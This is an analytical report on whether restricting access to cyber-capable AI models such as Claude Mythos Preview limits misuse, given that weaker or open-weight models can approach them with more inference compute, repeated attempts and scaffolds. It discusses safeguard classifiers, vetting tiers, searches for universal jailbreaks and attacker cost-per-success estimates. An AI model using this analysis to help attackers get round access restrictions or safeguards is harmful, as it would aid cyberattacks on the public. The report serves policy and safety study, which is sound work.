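# Does restricting access to one AI model limit misuse when other models can match it with more compute?

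## What it means to restrict a model, and the argument that it is futile

An access restriction is any rule that keeps an AI model, or the version of it without safety measures, from the general public. Developers and governments adopt such rules when they think a model would help people do serious harm. In 2026 they were mostly worried about cyberattacks, and nearly all the evidence concerns cyberattacks too. A common objection is that these rules achieve nothing, because an attacker who cannot get one model can use another and run it for longer.

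The dispute took its present shape on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced that it had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview and had no plans to make it generally available. Instead, selected organisations would use it to find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme named Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million they got back. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

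The model went to about 50 organisations in April and about 200 from June, though reports differ on the numbers. Anthropic listed eleven launch partners besides itself and mentioned "over 40" more. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, put the initial group at roughly 50 and added about 150, which gives the total of roughly 200 in Tolomia (2026), *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) gives about 150 for the April preview, which looks like the June addition misdated by two months.

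Anthropic's main reason was that the same skill serves defence and attack. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. Many people and programs can find a flaw without being able to build the exploit, as was the case with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the same test. Anthropic engineers without security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

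Anthropic never claimed that it could keep such abilities out of circulation. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most from these models in the long run, but think attackers could gain first. They present the limited release as a way to let defenders start "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". By June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the technical report on the model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

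Sceptics responded within two weeks. In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public its successes and little else. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but the company had not published how often the model raised false alarms. Carlini and colleagues have a partial answer, which applies only to flaws that a tool can confirm. For errors in how a program handles memory, a checking tool confirms each crash, and they had found no false alarms in their search of the video software FFmpeg.

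Schneier and Lie also saw no reason to think Mythos Preview was unique. OpenAI had just announced a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and for wider vetted access, so that people who know medical devices or industrial control systems could use the model too. They did not conclude that Anthropic should have released it to everyone.

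### From withholding to public release with safeguards

The strictest restriction is to withhold a model so that only the developer's own staff can run it. Mythos Preview began that way. Anthropic opened an early version to its employees on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage internal systems, and brought in outside partners later. Under vetted access, the developer admits only people or organisations it has approved, as in Glasswing. A developer can also release a model to everyone with safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. This is still a restriction because the public cannot use the model without those safeguards.

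Anthropic now applies both vetted access and safeguarded release to the same model. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released on 9 November share an underlying model and cost the same, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

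This pairing began on 9 June with the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Less than three months earlier, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The new safeguards included a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When one of them flagged a request about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. It also kept all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Both models went offline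 for a time after a US export control directive, and Anthropic brought them back with new safeguards.

Vetting varies at least as much as safeguards do. Under the current rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a lone researcher can apply for the lowest tier, which includes Mythos, with a government photo ID and a description of the work. Anthropic aims to decide in two days. Firms that attack clients' systems with permission need a higher tier, which admits only organisations and caps each at 75 users. The top tier, for tests on systems such as power grids, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier in October. The safeguards loosen with each higher tier, but some uses, such as extortion, are banned in all of them. "Vetted access" covered about 50 institutions in April and by November could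 include an individual bug hunter, so anyone describing what it prevents has to specify which vetting rules they mean.

OpenAI's newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, differs from the public GPT-6 Astra in its training and not only in its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes it as a security-tuned version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, the model is trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits that a researcher sets. A select group of approved customers in a programme called Daybreak Red got it first, with the rest of the programme to follow. OpenAI rates its cyber abilities as Critical, the top level of the company's own scale. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that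 OpenAI limited the launch out of concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. Astra is public, but OpenAI does not open all of its cyber capabilities equally to every user, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Safeguards can make two models of the same generation differ widely in how often they respond to the same kind of request. In OpenAI's tests of the previous generation, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work and the public GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These figures don't measure how well the public model resists a user who is determined to trick it.

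Developers also restrict models for reasons other than misuse. In *Cut Off*, Leicht points to the shortage of computing power and to distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger one's answers. The futility argument concerns only misuse, and a restriction that failed against attackers could still serve these other purposes.

### What a shut-out attacker can work with

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model on a task, as opposed to training it. Every token a model reads or writes uses some, and developers charge by the token, so for most users more inference compute means a larger bill. Users can pay for a longer attempt, in which the model reasons and experiments until it reaches its token budget, the maximum amount of text allowed for one attempt. They can also pay for many separate attempts and keep the ones that worked.

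Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, gives an idea of the costs. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on it about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. But as the researchers point out, nobody could have picked out that run beforehand, so $50 is a misleading price. A better measure is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If only that flaw counts as a success, the cost is the full total of just under $20,000. If the several dozen other findings count too, it is a few hundred dollars each. Comparisons between models can vary just as widely depending on what counts as a success.

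The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos Preview was simple. The researchers put the program under test in a sealed-off environment, told the model in one paragraph to look for a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, then ran separate copies on different files, starting with the highest rated. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. Someone with a weaker model can build the same scaffold, or a more elaborate one that makes up for some of the weakness.

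Where the substitute runs also matters. People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, which are the numbers set by training. The developer never sees the requests, and users can train away the model's refusals, but they have to own or rent the hardware.

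### The argument in four premises

Doubt about whether Mythos Preview was unique does not by itself show that restricting it was pointless. To reach that conclusion the argument needs all of the following:

1. Another model is available to the attacker.
2. More inference compute or a better scaffold lifts that model to the level that the harm requires.
3. The attacker can pay for this and is able to operate it.
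4. The other model's safeguards are no stronger than those the restricted model would have had on public release.

Therefore the restriction prevents nothing.

The second premise requires only that the substitute be capable enough to make the harm possible, even if it is weaker than the restricted model. The capability needed may be far lower for an attack on a neglected hospital network than for an attack on a current web browser.

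Availability fails if rival models of similar strength are also restricted. In June 2026, while Mythos was restricted, OpenAI offered its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. A rival's benchmark score therefore doesn't show that it is a substitute unless we also know who could use it and which version they could use.

A capability curve plots a model's success rate against its token budget. If the weaker model's curve flattens below the level an attack needs, no budget is large enough, which would be evidence against the claim about compute and scaffolds. If the curve keeps rising, the matching budget is the amount at which the weaker model reaches the result that the stronger one gets at a stated budget. A reported match would be less convincing if the testers had helped the weaker model in a way no real attacker could, for instance by showing it where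 the flaw was. Findings about cyberattacks may also not apply to other dangers. A model can test a thousand candidate exploits on a copy of the software for the price of the tokens, while a step in a biology laboratory takes materials and days of work however much text the model produces.

The attacker then has to be able to afford the compute needed to match the restricted model. Someone also has to build the scaffold, recognise a good result and take over when the model gets stuck. If a substitute performs as well as Mythos Preview for a specialist but not for the untrained engineers who got their exploit overnight, the premise fails for a group larger than the specialists for whom it holds.

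The premise fails on safeguards if the substitute refuses more reliably than the restricted model would have, or if its developer is more likely to notice the attacker and close the account. An open-weight substitute poses neither obstacle. An attacker who makes up for a closed model's weakness by sending it thousands of requests can be easier to catch, because each request gives the developer another chance to notice.

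Which premise matters most depends on the case. The nearest substitute for Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2, which is the same model, so an attacker who could get past Fable's classifiers would need no extra compute. In April, Mythos Preview had no publicly available version, so the argument depended on how much a weaker model could be improved.

The premises may also become true only over time. All four may hold in November for an attack that no public model could have managed in April, and the restriction would still have delayed attackers by some months. Anthropic asked for no more than that. The claim that a restriction prevents nothing is much stronger than the claim that it will not last, because it requires all four premises to hold from the first day for every attacker who matters.

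## How extra inference compute raises a model's performance

A model can use extra inference compute to make one longer attempt at a task (serial scaling) or many separate attempts (parallel scaling). The two methods have different limits, and on some tasks neither helps much.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

In a long attempt, the model can build on its own work. It runs a command, reads the error message and changes its plan. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so very long attempts need compaction. When the limit is near, the model writes a summary of its work so far, which replaces the original text. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* to run attempts of up to 30 million tokens. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has published much of the evidence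 on this subject.

Separate attempts learn nothing from one another. They help because models generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different approach each time. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent with 10 attempts and 92 per cent with 50. It takes 59 attempts to reach 95 per cent. Each attempt adds less than the one before. The second adds 4.75 percentage points and the 50th adds about 0.4.

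This formula makes even a very weak model look dangerous. If Claude Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts meant a constant 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt, about 600 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

The formula can overestimate the benefit of repeated attempts because an average success rate usually mixes easy tasks with impossible ones. Suppose a model averages 5 per cent across 100 software flaws because it can exploit ten of them half the time and the other ninety never. Ten attempts at each flaw would then exploit just under 10 per cent of them, whereas the formula predicts 40 per cent, and no number of attempts would exploit more than 10 per cent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which half the tasks are certain successes and half are impossible. The formula predicts that two attempts at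 each task will solve three quarters of them, but they will still solve only half.

Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that whenever this happens, applying the formula to the average success rate gives only an upper bound. In the data they analysed, nearly all of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between tasks, and repeated attempts at any one task were close to independent. Extra attempts are therefore more useful to an attacker who will accept any victim, because they can try other targets until an attack works. An attacker with one particular target can't tell in advance whether another hundred attempts have a real chance of success or the model cannot do the task at all.

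Whether a model does better with one long attempt or several shorter ones on the same total budget depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that had the whole budget with ten attempts that had a tenth each, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model repairs real software, splitting raised it only from 67 to 70 per cent, and didn't help until the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Below that, each of the ten attempts ran out of tokens before making any real progress.

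### Recognising a success

All these figures for separate attempts are valid only if somebody can pick out the attempt that worked. This is unusually easy in hacking. Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text that proves the break-in. In Anthropic's search for memory errors in real software, a tool provided a similar check by confirming crashes.

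Without such a check, the user needs another way to choose among the answers. One common method is a majority vote, but as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick point out that if that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to select it. In an experiment on hard geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60 to 69 per cent, but the share for which the selection method returned the correct answer stayed at 38 per cent.

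An imperfect checker can improve results, but only to a limit. If it picks the right candidate 88 per cent of the time when there is one, accuracy cannot exceed 88 per cent, however many candidates the model produces. Checkers also accept some wrong answers, and more attempts create more opportunities for this error. According to earlier work that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) builds on, software tests that pass faulty code limit what repeated attempts can achieve, and the best number of attempts is often small.

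McFadyen and colleagues measured how much reliable feedback helps a model within a single long attempt. They let models submit an answer, reason further and resubmit. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 percentage points with the feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gap was much smaller, with gains of 16 points with feedback and 13 without, perhaps because a model repairing software can test its fixes by running the code. The three other benchmarks showed no significant difference between the conditions in how often the models eventually succeeded.

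An attacker can get this feedback from a private copy of the target software. A live network also provides it, but a failed attempt there may alert the defenders.

### Fifty million tokens on cyber tasks

Until late 2025, a bigger token budget seldom changed the outcome of a cyber test, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how this changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tests on leading models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step by the model and the response to it. Success rates kept rising as budgets grew, and rose more for the newer models, which made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow.

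In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The success rate at T tokens is therefore about a + b × log₂(T), where b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, every further 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, first to 100 million tokens and then to 200 million.

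The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

Almost anyone could afford these attempts. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid around $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. The large bills that AISI worries about come from running many tasks many times to get reliable statistics.

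AISI acknowledges that the study included too few attempts to pin down exact success rates, and that it could not determine how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. The tasks were also narrow exercises designed to be solvable, with no defenders working against the model. The results are good evidence that more inference compute helps on problems of this kind, but weaker evidence about attacks on a company that is watching its network.

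### What a success costs

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is $200 on average if each attempt costs $10 and works 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of at least one success would have to budget for 59 attempts, or $590. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a similar measure to compare language models in general.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that this measure suits cyberattacks because attackers can often try many systems, lose nothing by failing and need to succeed only occasionally. A model with a 5 per cent success rate can seem incapable even when each success costs only $200. The measure is less suitable where failures have consequences, as when a target notices the attempt. It also leaves out the wages of anyone who sets up the runs and reads the results.

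As the spending limit on each attempt rises, the cost per success follows a U-shaped curve. On a hard task, for example, attempts might succeed 2 per cent of the time when stopped at $1, 16 per cent at $4 and 25 per cent at $10. If every attempt uses its full budget, a success costs $50, $25 and $40 respectively. Hardly any attempts succeed when the budget is too small, and when it is too large the user keeps paying for attempts that went wrong long ago. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

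*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), a study from July, also shows the right-hand side of the U. The study gave agents, meaning models that act through software tools, up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, and calculated what the results would have been with a limit of $0.80. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, the larger allowance raised the success rate from 76 to 86 per cent, but the cost per solved challenge rose by about 40 per cent. Each additional solution cost over four times the average for the earlier ones. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible for the money would stop near the bottom of the U, while one who needs to break into a particular system would keep paying.

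### Other subjects and longer tasks

AISI then tested other subjects because cyber tasks might have been a special case. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises results from seven benchmarks, and the paper by McFadyen and colleagues gives the details. Two benchmarks use AISI's existing cyber data. On the other five, the team ran six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same simple scaffold, with ten attempts at each task.

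According to the summary, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent on software engineering and about 22 per cent on maths and academic questions, though Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. These appear to be relative increases and not percentage points, since in the paper the whole climb on that exam from 64,000 to 5 million tokens comes to only 11.9 points. The paper measures its gains from the budgets that other testers normally use, and the picture for software looks quite different:

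| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
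| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two sets of figures are compatible because software testers already allow many millions of tokens, so most of the improvement has happened before the paper's measurements begin. A claim that more compute improves a model by some percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the starting budget, and an attacker who already uses a lot of compute has less to gain than the 25 per cent suggests. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because it is based on twelve problems and varied widely between models.

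On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget, though slowly, and so were all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The highest scores these models can reach on those tasks are therefore still unknown, at least with this scaffold.

The curves keep rising partly because longer tasks need more tokens, so each increase in the budget lets the model solve a few more. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve it. The number of tokens follows a power law, growing in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

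AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These figures are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than the power law allows. Under that law, an hour-long task should take at most sixty times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend. AISI could include only tasks that some agent had solved, so the law gives the minimum number of tokens for feasible tasks. It cannot show that enough tokens would solve a problem on which every model has failed.

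Extra inference compute lets a model finish much longer tasks. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete with 80 per cent success from about 2 hours of human work to about 14 hours. A test with too small a budget will first miss a model's ability to complete long tasks, such as serious intrusions.

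### Where more compute buys little

Performance plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where a grader marks responses to medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and several hundred times that budget added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues more cautiously say that the models may lack the medical knowledge, but that the grader or the scaffold could also be at fault. Ten separate attempts raised the chance from 50 to 78 per cent that at least one answer would reach a fixed score, but a patient could not tell which one.

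Models also get stuck on one answer. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, most failed attempts ended with plenty of tokens left because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer and the software stopped it. Extra reasoning can even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open-weight models on competition maths problems with up to 16,000 tokens and found that accuracy peaked at around 12,000 and then fell.

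Extra compute doesn't always help much on hacking tasks either. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint evaluation published by a group of government bodies in January 2026, included two unnamed open models. Doubling the token limit for one of them, "Model E", from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to its success rate of around 10 per cent on Cybench, even though it had hit the lower limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts. In 55 per cent of its attempts across the exercise, Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29 per cent it issued an identical command at least three times in a row.

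Model E might have done better by starting over than by making longer attempts. On InterCode, an easier set of hacking tasks, it tried each of 79 tasks ten times, and on 39 of them it succeeded on some tries and failed on others. A test that only lengthens the attempts can therefore underestimate what an attacker would achieve by restarting.

Stronger models did gain from extra spending on Cybench, so the benchmark does not explain Model E's failure. When Kassianik and colleagues let agents spend more than $0.80 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because it had already solved over 90 per cent of the challenges for less. A model that gains little from extra spending may therefore be unable to do the tasks or may have few left to solve, and readers need its success rate to know which.

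Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on a defensive task, answering 31 questions about two simulated attacks by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 changed its score by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. The extra money often paid for more searches after an agent had already missed the important clue.

A defender who looks for flaws in their own software is doing the same work as an attacker and can expect similar returns from extra compute, so we can't conclude that compute favours attackers over defenders in general. The logs are also an old public dataset, and three of the models earned about half the points from the questions alone, so they had probably seen some of the answers in training.

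### Why biology may be different

Extra inference compute may help less with biological misuse because a model cannot run the laboratory test itself. In the formula for repeated attempts, k is then the number of experiments someone carries out, which does not increase when the model generates more tokens.

AI helps with the text-based part of the work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol of people who had only the internet. The same models could outdo human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Both findings are about the quality of advice, and following it in a laboratory takes manual skills that a novice may not have.

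In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the help extends to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together simulated a virology workflow. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

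Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Pooling all the data, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

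So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative and makes a very large benefit from the models of that time unlikely.

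The trial also provides some indirect evidence on compute. People in the AI group used between almost no tokens and 1.4 million over the eight weeks, and the heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison is weak, because participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Even the heaviest user used less than a thirtieth of the tokens AISI allowed for a single cyber attempt. The novices may have lacked the ability to recognise a bad answer. On one of the harder tasks, the models frequently suggested the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right ones no more often than the other group.

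Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models, more practised users and tools that automate laboratory work could increase the benefit. Automation would be the most relevant of these to inference compute, because a model that controlled the equipment could use the results of its own experiments to correct its mistakes. Each attempt would still use up materials and take as long as the cells need to grow.

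## How much compute a weaker model needs to match a stronger one

A weaker model can replace a restricted one only if it can reach the necessary capability with compute the attacker can afford. On some tasks, doubling the tokens is enough. On others, the weaker model has never succeeded, so nobody knows how much compute it would need or whether any amount would be enough.

### Calculating the matching budget

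Suppose the success rates of two models both rise by a fixed number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in budget, which is the pattern AISI found on its cyber tasks. At budget B, the stronger model succeeds S per cent of the time and the weaker model W per cent. If the weaker model gains g points per tenfold increase, it needs (S − W)/g such increases to make up the difference. Its matching budget is therefore

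B × 10^((S − W)/g)

In an invented example, the stronger model succeeds 60 per cent of the time at $10 a run, and the weaker model 30 per cent. If the weaker model gains 15 points per tenfold increase in spending, it needs two such increases to close the 30-point gap, so a run costs $1,000, or 100 times as much. If it gains only 7.5 points, it needs four, and a run costs $100,000, or 10,000 times as much. Halving the slope squares the multiple, so a modest error in the slope can change the multiple greatly. AISI's example of 5.4 points per doubling is about 18 points per tenfold increase, which would give a multiple of just under 50.

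The multiple can also depend on how much compute the stronger model uses. The table continues the example with a stronger model that gains 15 points for every tenfold increase in its compute.

| Stronger model's budget per run | Its success rate | Matching budget if the weaker model gains 15 points | Matching budget if the weaker model gains 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 45% | $100 | $1,000 |
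| $10 | 60% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 | 75% | $10,000 | $10 million |

If the two models' slopes are equal, the gap is 30 points at every budget, so the weaker model always needs 100 times as much compute to match the stronger one. If the weaker model's slope is shallower, the gap widens as budgets grow, and the compute it needs rises from 1,000 to 100,000 times as much.

Real curves can't stay straight indefinitely, because no success rate exceeds 100 per cent. If the weaker model's curve flattens at 50 per cent, the model can still match the 45 per cent in the first row, but no amount of compute will get it to 60 per cent.

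These multiples apply to longer runs, but an attacker may do better by repeating short ones. If the weaker model has a 30 per cent chance of success on a given task, three separate $10 runs give it a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That is higher than the stronger model's chance in a single run, and it costs $30 rather than $1,000. But if the weaker model always succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest, repeating the runs doesn't help.

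Low token prices can offset the need for many more tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. V4-Pro could therefore use about 70 times as many tokens as Opus for the same money. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, V4-Pro's success rate was comparable to that of Opus 4.5, a model five months older, even without extra tokens. On the tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

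### Where extra compute has closed the gap

Researchers were estimating this trade-off before AI agents could work on a task for hours. Villalobos's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far developers could cut training compute and make up for it with more inference compute, which is the compute used to run the model. In the most favourable case, where a model makes repeated attempts at problems whose answers are easy to check, up to a million times as much inference compute could make up for a 1,000-fold cut in training compute. When answers are hard to check, the limit was a tenfold cut in training compute, which required about 28 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces these estimates.

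Villalobos estimated that several techniques combined could match the effect of 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute. A factor of 100 was then roughly the difference between one generation of GPT models and the next, so a model could in principle match its successor on suitable tasks. Hacking should be one of the more suitable tasks because success is easy to confirm. The price could still be prohibitive, since a million-fold increase in inference compute turns a one-cent request into a $10,000 one. The estimates are also old and describe models that used very little inference compute. Current models reason at length before they answer, which already captures some of the gains that were available in 2023.

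A more recent comparison involves far smaller multiples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, with Speciale, a variant of the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 trained with looser limits on reasoning length. The table gives each model's score and the average number of tokens it generated per problem.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 95.0% (15,000) | 96.0% (23,000) |
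| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 97.5% (16,000) | 99.2% (27,000) |
| HMMT November 2025 (maths) | 93.3% (15,000) | 94.4% (25,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench (maths) | 83.3% (18,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 90.7% (13,000) | 88.7% (27,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.9% (8,000) | 85.7% (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.7% (15,000) | 30.6% (35,000) |

On the four maths tests, Speciale scored slightly higher than the stronger model using 1.5 to 2.5 times the tokens, but the margins are small enough to count as a match. On the two tests that depend most on knowledge, it scored six or seven points lower, even with about twice the tokens. Some of Speciale's improvement over the standard version may come from its different training, so an attacker who only gave the standard version more tokens might not get the same result.

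In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues kept the model fixed. They had a small open model with 4 billion parameters write 16 answers to each question. They then showed it the question again with four of those answers, picked at random, and asked for a better one. They did this 16 times to get a new set of answers, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They picked one of the final answers at random, so the gain did not depend on anyone recognising the right one.

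The method raised the small model's score on AIME 2025 from 44 to 73 per cent, matching DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, two much larger reasoning models that did not use it. It required about 160 answers per question, where a normal user would ask for one. A simple majority vote among the same number of answers reached 68 per cent, so most of the improvement came from generating many answers. The gains were smaller on programming, from 50 to 57 per cent, and on graduate-level knowledge questions, from 42 to 47 per cent.

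Using a weaker model in place of a stronger one can even save money. With the same method, Google's lightweight Gemini 3 Flash raised its score from 38 to 59 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. It outperformed the more powerful Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost.

Venkatraman and colleagues treat the share of questions with at least one correct answer in the set as an upper bound on the method's accuracy. The accuracy of a single answer approaches this bound as the rounds continue. Writing more answers at the start raises the bound, but only if the model sometimes gets the question right.

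### Long attacks on simulated networks

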